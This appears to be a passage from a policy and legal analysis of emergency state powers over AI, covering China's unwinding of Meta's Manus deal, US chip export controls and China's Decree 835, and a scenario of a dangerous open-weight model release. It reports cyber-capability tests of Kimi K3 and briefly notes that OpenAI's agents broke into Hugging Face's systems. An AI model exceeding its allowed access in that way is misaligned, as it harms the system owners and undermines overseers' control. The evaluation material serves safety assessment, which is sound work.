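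China could reply that Manus had been a Beijing company less than six months before the sale, and that a quick move abroad should not let a company escape a security review. That is reasonable, but a claim based on origin has no obvious limit. By the same reasoning, Britain could block the sale of a company that had left London for San Francisco ten years earlier, because its founders were British and had written the first version of its software in London. A time limit would help, as would a test of how much the current product depends on work done in the home country.

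China has instead made the claim broader and more explicit. Tolomia reports that rules in force since 1 July let regulators block or reverse cross-border deals involving technology, talent or data of Chinese origin, wherever the company is incorporated. Founders now at least have advance warning, which the Manus founders did not get.

### Why Meta and the founders complied

Chinese officials could not seize Manus's shares in Singapore. But if Meta had refused to sell, it would have owned a company whose chief executive and chief scientist could not leave China. Manus had no foundation model of its own, so Meta had bought a product and, to a large extent, the team that knew how to improve it. That team was worth less to Meta when it was divided between Singapore and Beijing.

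The exit ban gave the founders a more personal reason to cooperate. Chinese law allows the government to stop citizens from leaving, without a conviction, if it believes they may endanger national security. The reported plan to lift the ban came only once the separation from Meta was well advanced, which suggests that the government was using the ban as leverage, although no official said so. If China never formally acknowledged the ban, the founders would have had trouble challenging it.

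China's pressure came from what it could do to Manus's founders, since the exit bans did not give it control over the business. Gao and Song report that the founders ran the company through daily video calls with Singapore and that none of its roughly 150 employees left. Manus's revenue rose about fivefold in three months, to nearly $1.5 million a day.

That growth also made the order easier to carry out, because Tencent and the other former shareholders could buy Manus back at the December price when it was probably worth much more. Tencent also had a political reason to help, since it is a Chinese company that depends on its government's goodwill. The money would have been harder to raise if Manus had been failing. China had less to gain from pressuring Manus's Chinese affiliates, because the company had closed its main operation in China.

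Meta earns revenue from China even though the country blocks Facebook and Instagram, because Chinese exporters advertise on them to reach customers abroad. Meta's annual report for 2024 attributed about $18 billion of revenue to China, roughly 11 per cent of its total. There is no public evidence that China threatened this income, but Meta had good reason not to risk it over a $2 billion purchase.

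Other governments would struggle to copy this method. China was dealing with its own citizens, who came to Beijing when officials summoned them, while Clearview's managers could avoid Europe. Future founders may stay away or move abroad before their product becomes famous. Britain could arrest a foreign executive in London on suspicion of a crime, but holding someone only to pressure their employer would be hard to defend in court.

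### The response from Singapore and the United States

China needed cooperation from Meta, the founders and the investors who paid for the buy-back, but not from Singapore's government, which did not resist. On 6 July Chee Hong Tat, Singapore's national development minister, said that the government had not needed to comment because nobody had broken Singapore's law. He added that a technology company's home country decides whether the company may move to Singapore, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

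Chee went beyond neutrality by accepting that Manus still had a home country other than Singapore a year after moving to Singapore, which is much of what China was claiming. Singapore wants to attract companies from both China and the United States, and Chee said it respected both countries' security concerns. Objecting on behalf of one start-up could have damaged that position.

The United States took no publicly known legal step to save the purchase. It had few useful options, because an American court could not make China let the founders leave. The US government was also poorly placed to argue that Manus had no ties to China, because its Treasury had examined an American investment in the company on the assumption that those ties existed.

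### A change of owner, not a shutdown

Manus became independent eighteen weeks after the order and almost eight months after the commerce ministry announced its review. Its agent kept running throughout. Gao and Song report that the company added one or two features a week, about as many as at its peak in late 2025. If the agent had been dangerous, the order would have changed who owned it while the number of people using it grew.

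China's apparent aim was to keep valuable technology out of American ownership, not to stop a dangerous system, so it had time to wait for a buyer. The slow pace therefore does not mean that the order failed, and the case is poor evidence of how quickly China could act in an emergency.

Control over founders could sometimes work faster. Chinese officials could have told Xiao to ask the Singapore team, on their next video call, to switch off the service. But the team might have refused if it believed Xiao was acting under duress. Meta, which owned Manus at the time, could also have told the team to keep the service running or revoked the founders' access to the servers.

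## American chip controls and China's blocking rules

China could undo the sale of Manus because it controlled people the company needed. The United States has comparable leverage over AI hardware because the factories that make advanced chips depend on American machines and software. Since 2020 it has used that dependence to stop companies in other countries from selling chips to certain Chinese buyers, even when no American company takes part in the sale. China has responded with a decree that prohibits complying with such restrictions.

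### How a foreign chip comes under American law

Voetelink (2023) explains in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* that older American export rules cover a foreign product if controlled American components make up more than a certain share of it, typically 10 or 25 per cent. The foreign direct product rule can cover a product with no American parts if American technology, software or equipment was used to make it.

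Suppose a company in Seoul sells a powerful AI chip to a customer in Shanghai:

1. Engineers in Seoul design the chip with American software.
2. A factory in Taiwan makes it, using some machines from California.
3. A firm in Malaysia builds it into servers.
4. The servers go to the customer's data centre in Shanghai.

The chip never enters the United States, and none of these companies is American. Under the version of the rule for advanced computing, the sale still needs an American licence if it meets three conditions:

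- Production: the chip is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or it comes from a plant where a major piece of equipment is such a product. One essential machine is enough, even if it only tests the chips.
- Performance: the chip is on the American list of advanced computing items or exceeds set limits.
- Destination: the seller knows that the chip is going to China, or into a computer that is going there.

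The Seoul company meets all three conditions, so it has to apply for a licence from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau behind the June letter to Anthropic. It could avoid the first condition only by finding a factory without American equipment, but almost every factory that can make such a chip uses some. Delivering the servers to the customer's data centre in Malaysia wouldn't help either, because in 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they take delivery.

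BIS cannot search a company's office in Seoul, but it can fine the company or cut it off from American suppliers. In 2023 Seagate, a hard-drive maker incorporated in Ireland, agreed to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Seagate could sell the drives to most customers without a licence. They came under the rule because Seagate had made them with machines that were direct products of listed technology. Seagate runs much of its business from California, so it had more to lose than a company with no American presence.

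### From Huawei to AI

The rule dates from 1959, and for about sixty years it covered mostly military and other sensitive goods. In May 2020 BIS applied it to Huawei, which according to Voetelink was the first time the rule had targeted a particular business. The first version covered chips that Huawei had designed, so it could still buy other firms' standard chips. In August BIS closed that gap by extending the rule to any sale in which Huawei played a part, including sales of basic commercial products. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best chips, stopped taking orders from Huawei in May and ended shipments in mid-September. Huawei's revenue fell by about 29 per cent in 2021, partly because it had also sold its cheaper phone brand.

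BIS applied the rule to whole countries for the first time in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That October it added versions for advanced chips and supercomputers in China and put 28 Chinese organisations under a stricter version of the Huawei rule. The purpose was to limit China's ability to develop advanced AI, especially for military use.

In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List, which names restricted foreign organisations, to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, alone or together. Under this "affiliates rule", a joint venture owned by ten listed companies with 5 per cent each would be covered, even though none of them controlled it, while a company with a single listed owner at 49 per cent would not. The United States suspended the rule for a year in a trade deal with China, then announced that it intended to apply it from November 2026. Suppliers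 therefore had to be ready to check who owned their customers, as well as whether the customers themselves were listed.

The controls on advanced chips remain in force in late 2026. BIS relaxed them in January 2026, when it began to consider applications to sell China somewhat older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. It tightened them in November with its rule on chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies.

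### Effects on Chinese AI

The controls have kept Chinese developers short of computing power without cutting them off. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance in its dataset of AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. American companies also spend more on data centres, so the controls explain only part of that gap. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips constrained the company more than money did.

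DeepSeek nevertheless trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips that it could buy legally. Nvidia had designed the H800 to stay just within the 2022 limits, and BIS did not restrict it until a year later. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. AiSeek's *US issues China-risk warning to companies with business interests there* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that overseas data centres supply 25 per cent of China's computing power for AI research in 2026. The institute thinks the share could reach a third next year. If these figures are roughly right, the November rule may matter more than lowering the speed limit for exported chips again.

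Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Washington was still dealing with the issue in early December 2026, when EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* appeared alongside news that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had agreed to testify about Nvidia's China-related chips.

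China has also made substitutes. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, though many observers had expected the controls to prevent this. But an American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions. Huawei also obtained parts by deception. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, estimated that TSMC made more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, that reached Huawei through an intermediary.

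*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) argues that controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits even if officials carry them out efficiently. That is fair if the aim is to keep a particular capability out of China for good, but it seems too pessimistic if the aim is to delay a rival by a year or two, because developers find each large training run harder to justify when chips are scarce.

The United States could not have achieved this much alone. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019. Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands restricted some of ASML's older machines that September. Taiwan mattered because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The controls still had gaps, and China bought enough of the machines that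 remained legal to account for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

Washington could threaten to use the direct product rule in these negotiations, since Dutch and Japanese machines also contain or depend on American technology. When BIS wrote a version for chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had their own controls. Even for the United States, then, direct control worked best when other governments cooperated.

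### American companies that run data centres abroad

Export controls apply mainly when someone sells or moves a chip. American companies also operate many of the foreign data centres where chips end up, which gives the United States another kind of leverage. A state may regulate its own companies abroad, so the US government could order an American cloud company to cut off a customer in Dublin or São Paulo.

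In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), Richardson, Yi and colleagues tried to measure how far this could extend. They searched 193 countries for data centres, supercomputers and computing clouds, and found 775 projects in 123 countries, with recorded investment of $360 billion. They asked an AI search tool the same question about each country, then checked every entry by hand against news articles, government announcements and industry reports. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the facility or provided cloud services there. Few projects published how many chips they had, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing power.

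| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country, excluding China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies thus ran fewer than one in five projects, but these included many of the most expensive. Richardson and colleagues combined this result with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. If American companies also operate 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, the American government could claim jurisdiction over about 76 per cent of the total:

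0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The large unknown category makes this figure uncertain. If American companies ran the same share of the unknown projects as of the known ones, they would account for 75 per cent of foreign investment, and the total would be close to 90 per cent. But Chinese projects are probably missing, because China publishes little about them. The data also include planned projects and end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction boom.

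Jurisdiction over an operator is also weaker than control over a model. A cloud company can close a customer's account, but a company that provides only a building and electricity might have to shut down everything the customer runs there. The host state could object, and Richardson and colleagues expect the US government would have to negotiate with it. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa each had more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

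Still, this leverage suits an emergency better than chip controls do, because an operator can stop a model that is already running. It resembles the Anthropic case, in which the government had to persuade only one American company. Britain could give similar orders to operators on its own territory, including American ones, but it has no group of large British cloud companies through which to act abroad.

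### Whether the chip rule goes too far

The United States bases the direct product rule on national security, so the rule's legality depends mostly on the protective principle. Voetelink rejects the simpler argument that a chip is American because it was made with American tools, since objects have no nationality in international law.

The American government probably learned to justify the rule on national security grounds from the 1982 dispute over oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union. It had used an earlier version of the rule to control that equipment, citing its foreign policy aims, and the European Community replied that no recognised basis for jurisdiction covered such aims. Since then, officials have cited national security each time they have extended the rule.

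Critics accept that this can justify stopping the sale of missile parts to an army, but they object to the versions for listed companies, which can cover almost any product with a chip in it. A French robot vacuum cleaner could need an American licence if a listed Chinese firm wanted to buy it, although anyone else in China could buy it without one. The usual reply is that a listed company could pass goods on to the military, but the military can buy these products in a shop, so this hardly explains the ban.

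The critics also question the US government's motives. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel held that states may define their own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith and may not relabel ordinary trade interests as security. The United States suspended the affiliates rule when China suspended controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The critics see a commercial bargain, but the suspension is weaker evidence of one than it seems, because weapons makers also need rare earths and a government can reasonably give up one security measure to get another. Still, it suggests that officials thought they could do without the affiliates rule.

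Voetelink defends the rule in principle. He accepts that it is a big step from espionage and counterfeiting to another country's AI research, but thinks AI has brought states into "uncharted waters". China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes strengthens the American case. He adds that the United States should explain better why each extension is necessary, especially for ordinary goods. His defence seems right for advanced AI chips, whose military value is easy to explain, but it does not justify applying the rule to goods such as vacuum cleaners.

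No court is likely to settle soon whether the rule is lawful. The International Court of Justice would need American consent to hear a complaint. The World Trade Organization's appeal body has no judges because the United States has blocked appointments, so a losing state can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing. American judges usually defer to the government on national security. Foreign governments that think the rule is unlawful therefore have more reason to respond with their own laws.

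### China's Decree 835

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved its Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction on 27 March 2026. Premier Li Qiang signed and promulgated them as Decree 835 on 7 April, according to the text and official commentary in *『中国反外国不当域外管轄条例』の公布・施行* (2026), a translation by CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade controls. They took effect that day, but the government did not publish them until 13 April, which is why some law firms give the later date.

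China's Ministry of Justice leads in deciding whether a foreign measure is improper. Xinhua's *Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) lists what officials must consider: whether the measure breaks international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection with the conduct, whether the measure harms China or its citizens and companies, and any other relevant factors. The law firm Reed Smith points out that the last item gives officials wide discretion.

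If officials find the measure improper, they can announce this, and nobody may then carry out the measure or help with it. Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption. The ministry can also issue an order to a particular company, and the penalties for disobeying include fines, trade restrictions and limits on entering or leaving China.

The decree creates a Malicious Entity List for foreigners who promote or take part in an improper foreign measure. The government can bar people on the list from China, freeze their property there and forbid Chinese companies to trade with them. It can extend these penalties to companies that a listed person or organisation controls or helps to run. Chinese companies can also sue anyone who harms them by carrying out such a measure.

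China already had blocking rules from January 2021 and a law against foreign sanctions from that June. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes the list as new and warns that "promote" might cover lobbying for foreign sanctions. Under another new provision, China claims the right to regulate conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with China. China therefore objects to how the United States uses extraterritorial law while claiming a similar power, much as it did with Manus.

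China's commerce ministry issued the country's first blocking order on 2 May 2026. The order concerned US sanctions on five Chinese refiners over Iranian oil, not chip controls, and it forbade Chinese citizens and organisations to recognise, enforce or comply with the sanctions. CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* treats the order and the new Decree 835 as parts of one system. However, the order was based on the 2021 rules and several older laws, as Reed Smith notes, so it was not the first use of the decree.

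That came on 15 May, according to the law firm CMS, when the Ministry of Justice acted against an EU investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In August it acted against an EU investigation of the online retailer JD.com. China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026) reports that the ministry barred people from assisting either investigation, both of which concerned foreign subsidies. According to CMS, both announcements concerned the EU's cross-border requests for information.

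These cases matter for AI because a regulator usually needs information before it can issue an order. If AISI asked a laboratory in Hangzhou for its test results, the ministry could forbid the laboratory to answer. Britain would then have to act on its own tests, if it could get access to the model.

### A company between two laws

Suppose the Seoul chip company has an office and a bank account in Shanghai, and has already signed a contract with its customer there when BIS refuses the licence. If the company delivers anyway, it risks an American fine and the loss of its design software. If it cancels, the customer may sue in a Chinese court, and the Chinese government could freeze the bank account or bar the company's managers from entering the country.

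The company's Chinese subsidiary could ask for an exemption to comply with the foreign measure, but its parent in Seoul could not, because the exemption is open only to Chinese citizens and organisations. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* warns that once Chinese officials have found a foreign measure improper, a company may be unable to cite it as a reason for ending a contract. The Chinese customer may also face legal trouble if it promised in the contract to respect American export law. Morgan Lewis mentions one such lawsuit, brought under the 2021 sanctions law, which the parties settled for 99.7 million yuan (about $14 million).

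European companies have faced the same problem since 1996, when the EU adopted a blocking statute against American sanctions. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about a German telephone company that had ended its contracts with an Iranian bank. The company's group earned about half its turnover in the United States. The court held that national judges must consider whether forcing a company to continue such contracts would cause it disproportionate losses. This is humane, but it weakens the statute, because the more a company stands to lose in America, the easier it is to justify obeying American law.

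The Seoul company would probably obey the United States, since it could survive without one customer but not without the means to design chips. A car maker that sells a third of its vehicles in China and buys little from the United States might obey China instead. A blocking statute changes a company's decision only when the state that adopts it has more leverage over the company than the state whose law it blocks.

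By the end of November 2026, China had used Decree 835 only against the two EU investigations. The decree leaves export controls to other Chinese rules where those exist, which may be part of the reason China had not used it against the chip rule. China also wants to keep buying foreign chips and machines, and punishing suppliers for obeying Washington could drive away those that still sell what is legal.

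### Retaliation

China has retaliated more effectively by restricting its own exports. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to sell certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, or if they were made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. These controls closely copied the American rules, and they were serious enough that the United States suspended its affiliates rule in return for China pausing them.

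On 30 November 2026 three American government bodies warned companies about Decree 835 and five other Chinese decrees. According to Stan's *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (2026), one of the other five allows the Chinese state to license a foreign chip design without its owner's consent in a national emergency. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that its measures were legitimate, and Global Times' *China rejects US business risk warning* (2026) reports that the ministry blamed American restrictions for the risks to business.

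Other states can copy any extraterritorial power over AI and use it for worse purposes, which is a substantial objection to such powers. The American government can answer that China began building its counter-sanctions laws years ago and would not have stopped if Washington had shown restraint. That is plausible, but each expansion of the American rule gave China a grievance and a model.

Britain would be more exposed than the United States. If it ordered cloud companies in London to stop hosting a Chinese model, China could put those companies on its list, even though they had acted entirely on British territory. A firm with a large Chinese business might then delay while its lawyers compared the penalties. Britain could reduce this risk by publishing its evidence and limiting the order to a few weeks. It could also ask for talks, since Decree 835 provides for consultation when China and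 another state both claim jurisdiction over the same conduct. China might still retaliate, but these steps would make a short safety order easier to distinguish from a trade restriction.

### Chip controls in an emergency

Chip controls can take legal effect quickly. BIS announced the advanced computing rule on 7 October 2022, and it applied two weeks later. The controls take much longer to affect AI, because developers keep the chips they already have. If the Seoul company's shipment stops in March, its customer can still release an already finished model in April, but may have to postpone a model it planned to train in the autumn.

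Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. DeepSeek needed 2,048 chips to train V3, but a single server with eight H200s can run R1. A blockade that made it impossible to train a successor would therefore leave thousands of companies and universities able to run the existing model.

Rented computing power is the main exception. If a foreign laboratory were training a dangerous model in an American company's data centre in Malaysia, the United States could order the operator to stop within hours. The order would help most during training, because closing the account would have little effect once the laboratory had copied the finished weights to its own machines.

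A government might also tell a developer that it will get next year's chips only if it delays this month's release. This works only if the developer expects to get the chips, so it could sway a laboratory that depends on licences for the H200 but not one already under a complete ban. Britain could make such a threat with the processor designs of Cambridge-based Arm, but it would have to ask the United States to withhold the AI chips themselves.

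## A dangerous open-weight model released abroad

Since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, an emergency power is most useful in the days before release, when officials still know little about the model. In July 2026, they had eleven days before the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

### The test and release of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and let people use it through its own service. The company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and calls it the first open model of its class. Moonshot AI promised to publish the weights by 27 July.

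AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the model's hacking abilities and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the deadline. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 per cent. Notebookcheck puts the American score at 76 per cent. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

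The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had completed it six and seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

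The comparison has several weaknesses. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users of those models would get less help. Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from the browser test alone. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, and the model started with access to the network.

The true success rate is also very uncertain. With one success in ten attempts, it could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 40 per cent. The rate matters because attackers can try many targets. At 10 per cent, someone who runs the model against 100 similarly weak networks should expect to get into about ten of them.

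Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, reports that Moonshot released the model's weights on 27 July, as promised. The 1.56-terabyte download was on Hugging Face, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). Moonshot AI announced in *Kimi K3开放日* that it was also publishing a report on how it had trained the model and some of the software it had used. Other developers could therefore learn from Moonshot's methods as well as copy the model.

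UK AISI had planned to run its standard set of hacking tests on Kimi K3 only after the weights came out. Testers get their best access to an open-weight model on the day its weights are released, but by then it is too late for an emergency power to stop the model.

No foreign government is known to have tried to prevent or delay the release. The American government was more concerned about copying. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable but defended open-weight models in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" for Chinese companies that stole technology this way. The Chinese government flatly rejected the accusation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Neither government was discussing whether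 the model was safe to publish.

US officials had already considered stronger measures against Chinese models and dropped them. In 2025 they discussed putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List and making American companies liable for breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) says that colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans. In June 2026, although an interagency panel had approved the listings, the administration also held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026).

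Leaving Kimi K3 alone was reasonable because tests showed that its hacking skills were well below those of models that companies already sold. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues for a policy between banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, starting with better evidence. Because the test results were not alarming, the case provides little evidence of what governments would do if they were, but its timetable is realistic for planning.

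### The same eleven days with a worse model

Suppose a developer in country A announces a model on day 0 and says it will release the weights on day 11. On day 7 AISI finds that the model completes the simulated attack nine times in ten. It can also take control of a device that many British electricity substations use. Britain sends the evidence to A's government, which replies that it will not interfere.

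Such a refusal is less likely than it may sound, because a model that can attack British substations can probably attack A's as well. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, four writers on Chinese technology estimated what Beijing would do with a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. None of them thought an unrestricted release was more likely than not. One reason was that China's state-owned companies have notoriously poor cybersecurity. Chinese regulators were also reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. But Kimi K3 came out with no visible official scrutiny, which led one of the four to raise their estimate of the odds of an unrestricted release.

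If A refuses outright, the model clause allows Britain to act at once. If A stays silent, Britain has to wait 48 hours, which leaves two days. In either case, Britain could give orders to several groups.

Britain could forbid the developer to publish the weights anywhere. A developer with few British customers could ignore the ban, so Britain should ask for something easier to accept, such as a 30-day delay. During the delay, the developer could keep selling access through its own service, with filters that block requests for help with hacking. It would lose some publicity but little income.

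**Hosting sites.** Britain could ask Hugging Face to refuse the files. The company has its headquarters in New York, so the American government could give it a binding order much more easily than Britain could. Hugging Face might agree voluntarily, since OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems that same July. But the developer could put the weights on a Chinese site instead, or share them through BitTorrent, which passes pieces of a file between users' computers and needs no central host. A file the size of Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second, so many people would already have the weights if a site removed them the next morning.

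**Cloud companies.** Kimi K3's weights are too large for the memory of a server with eight H200 chips, so an attacker would need at least two such servers to run it. Renting them at $3 per chip per hour would cost about $50 an hour, which a criminal gang can afford. Britain could order cloud companies on its territory not to run the model and to check the identity of anyone renting that much hardware. It could ask the United States to do the same with American operators abroad. Companies can recognise the published files, but not if the customer has encrypted or altered them. Volunteers also tend to make compressed versions of popular models, and these need less hardware.

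A ban on using the model in Britain would mostly affect people who obey the law. It should exempt security researchers, who need a copy of the model to find out what attackers can do with it.

The government could tell electricity companies to repair or disconnect the vulnerable devices. This requires no foreign cooperation, and AISI's test has already identified the flaw. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run attacks observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software. They conclude that AI does not yet create a way into well-maintained systems. This is more reassuring for offices than for substations, where replacing equipment can take months.

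A short delay is therefore useful even if the release is inevitable. If engineers can protect 3 per cent of the country's substations a day, a four-day delay lets them protect 12 per cent, and another 30 days would be enough to protect the rest. The order to the developer gives engineers time for this work, so ministers should issue the order and start the work on the same day.

Once copies exist, Britain can still remove the model from the best-known sites, which keeps it from people who are merely curious. It can also ask the developer not to publish a stronger version and to help defenders recognise attacks that use the model. Blocking the developer's website would achieve less than Indonesia's block on Grok did, because users would no longer need the website.

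### Acting inside the host state

British intelligence agencies, unlike the regulator, might be able to break into the developer's network before day 11 and delete or corrupt the weights. Even if this worked, Britain would need a legal justification for acting on A's territory without A's consent.

The ban on enforcement abroad is the most obvious obstacle. It rests on the principle of sovereignty, and governments disagree about how far that principle applies to remote operations. France says an unauthorised intrusion into its computer systems may violate its sovereignty. Britain has argued since 2018 that international law has no separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations, and that the main limit is the ban on intervention in other states' affairs. British ministers could rely on that view, but it would then be harder for them to object if A deleted a model from a laboratory in London.

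In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice defined intervention as coercing another state over matters it is entitled to decide freely. A state is normally free to decide whether a company may publish a product, and deleting the product takes that decision away from A. The same judgment supports Britain's use of economic pressure, because the court did not regard the American trade embargo on Nicaragua as unlawful intervention.

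Britain could reply that A is not free to endanger its neighbours. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration (1941), Canada had to pay for damage in Washington State caused by fumes from a Canadian smelter. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. A state must therefore take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to others from its territory, though it need not succeed. Sending A the test results matters legally because A can then no longer say that it did not know.

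However, unlike fumes, which cross a border by themselves, a published model harms Britain only if somebody uses it to attack. It's also unclear whether the duty applies to software. In 2021 Britain said that state practice had not yet established a binding rule of this kind for activities in cyberspace, and A's lawyers would quote that statement.

#### Countermeasures

If A has broken its duty, Britain may respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make A comply. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Britain must first call on A to meet its obligation, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

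Countermeasures have to target the state, not the company. Suspending a trade concession or the landing rights of A's airline would fit the rules well, but probably wouldn't change A's mind in four days. Deleting the weights would be quicker but harder to justify, because it solves Britain's problem directly instead of persuading A to solve it. If a court later found that A had broken no duty, the British operation would also have been unlawful from the start.

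#### Necessity

Necessity is the more natural defence here because it doesn't depend on any wrongdoing by A. Under Article 25 of the same 2001 articles, a state may break an obligation in exceptional cases if it meets strict conditions. The table applies these conditions to an operation that deletes the developer's weights.

| Condition | Four days before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| An essential interest is at stake | Yes: lives and the electricity supply | Yes |
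| The danger is grave and imminent | Arguable: the flaw is real, but no one has planned an attack yet | Easier to show |
| The act is the only way to avert the danger | Doubtful: Britain can also protect its substations | No: other copies exist |
| The act does not seriously harm an essential interest of A or of other states | Probably, if only the model is affected | Probably |
| The obligation does not exclude a plea of necessity | Yes for sovereignty, no for the ban on force | The same |
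| Britain has not contributed to the situation | No, if it ignored a known flaw for years | The same |

The International Court of Justice applied these conditions strictly in 1997. Hungary had abandoned its part of a Danube dam project agreed with Czechoslovakia because it feared for its drinking water and wildlife. The court accepted that these were essential interests but rejected the defence because the dangers were too uncertain, Hungary had other ways to deal with them, and it had helped to bring the situation about. The court added that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain enough.

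AISI's test would give Britain better evidence than Hungary had, because anyone with access to the model could repeat it. The "only way" condition is much harder to meet. According to the Commission's commentary, a state can't plead necessity if it has another lawful option, even a more expensive or less convenient one. Disconnecting the vulnerable devices might be very expensive but would be lawful, so Britain could succeed only if it could not protect enough substations in time and had already tried the developer, the hosting sites and A.

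The operation would also have to be able to prevent the release. The developer probably keeps backups, and employees could upload one from another building. If British officials expect the weights to be released anyway, they can't claim that deleting one copy will avert the danger. The defence is therefore available for a few days at most, and it ends once a member of the public downloads the weights.

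None of this could justify bombing a data centre. Necessity can never excuse a breach of the ban on the use of force. Self-defence would not apply either, because it requires an armed attack and publishing a model's weights is not one.

### The *Torrey Canyon*

On 18 March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground on a reef between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly, outside British waters, with about 120,000 tons of crude oil. The British navy sprayed detergent on the slick while a Dutch salvage team tried to pull the ship free. The salvage failed and the hull broke. From 28 March, British aircraft bombed the wreck for three days to burn the remaining oil.

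Britain offered no legal justification. It stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else first. No government protested, and the International Law Commission later used the case to illustrate necessity.

The case does resemble the release of a dangerous model. A foreign private company had created the danger, the harm was about to reach Britain, and the foreign government could not prevent it. Britain also tried milder measures before the extreme one. But the case is a weak precedent for deleting a model, for several reasons.

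The tanker lay on the high seas, where no state is sovereign, whereas the developer's servers are in A. An operation against them overrides a government that has considered the matter and said no, while Liberia had no policy of letting the oil spill. The ship was also beyond saving by the time the bombing started, but the developer's model is a valuable product with millions of legitimate uses.

The oil was also already on the beaches of Cornwall, where everyone could see it, so Britain did not have to persuade anyone that the danger was serious. Evidence that a model is dangerous, by contrast, comes from tests that most governments cannot repeat, and publishing the details could help attackers.

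The biggest difference is that an open-weight model can be copied, unlike oil. Britain waited ten days, by which time much of the cargo had leaked, but burning the rest still reduced the damage. Ten days after an open-weight model's release, destroying any one copy would be useless because others would remain.

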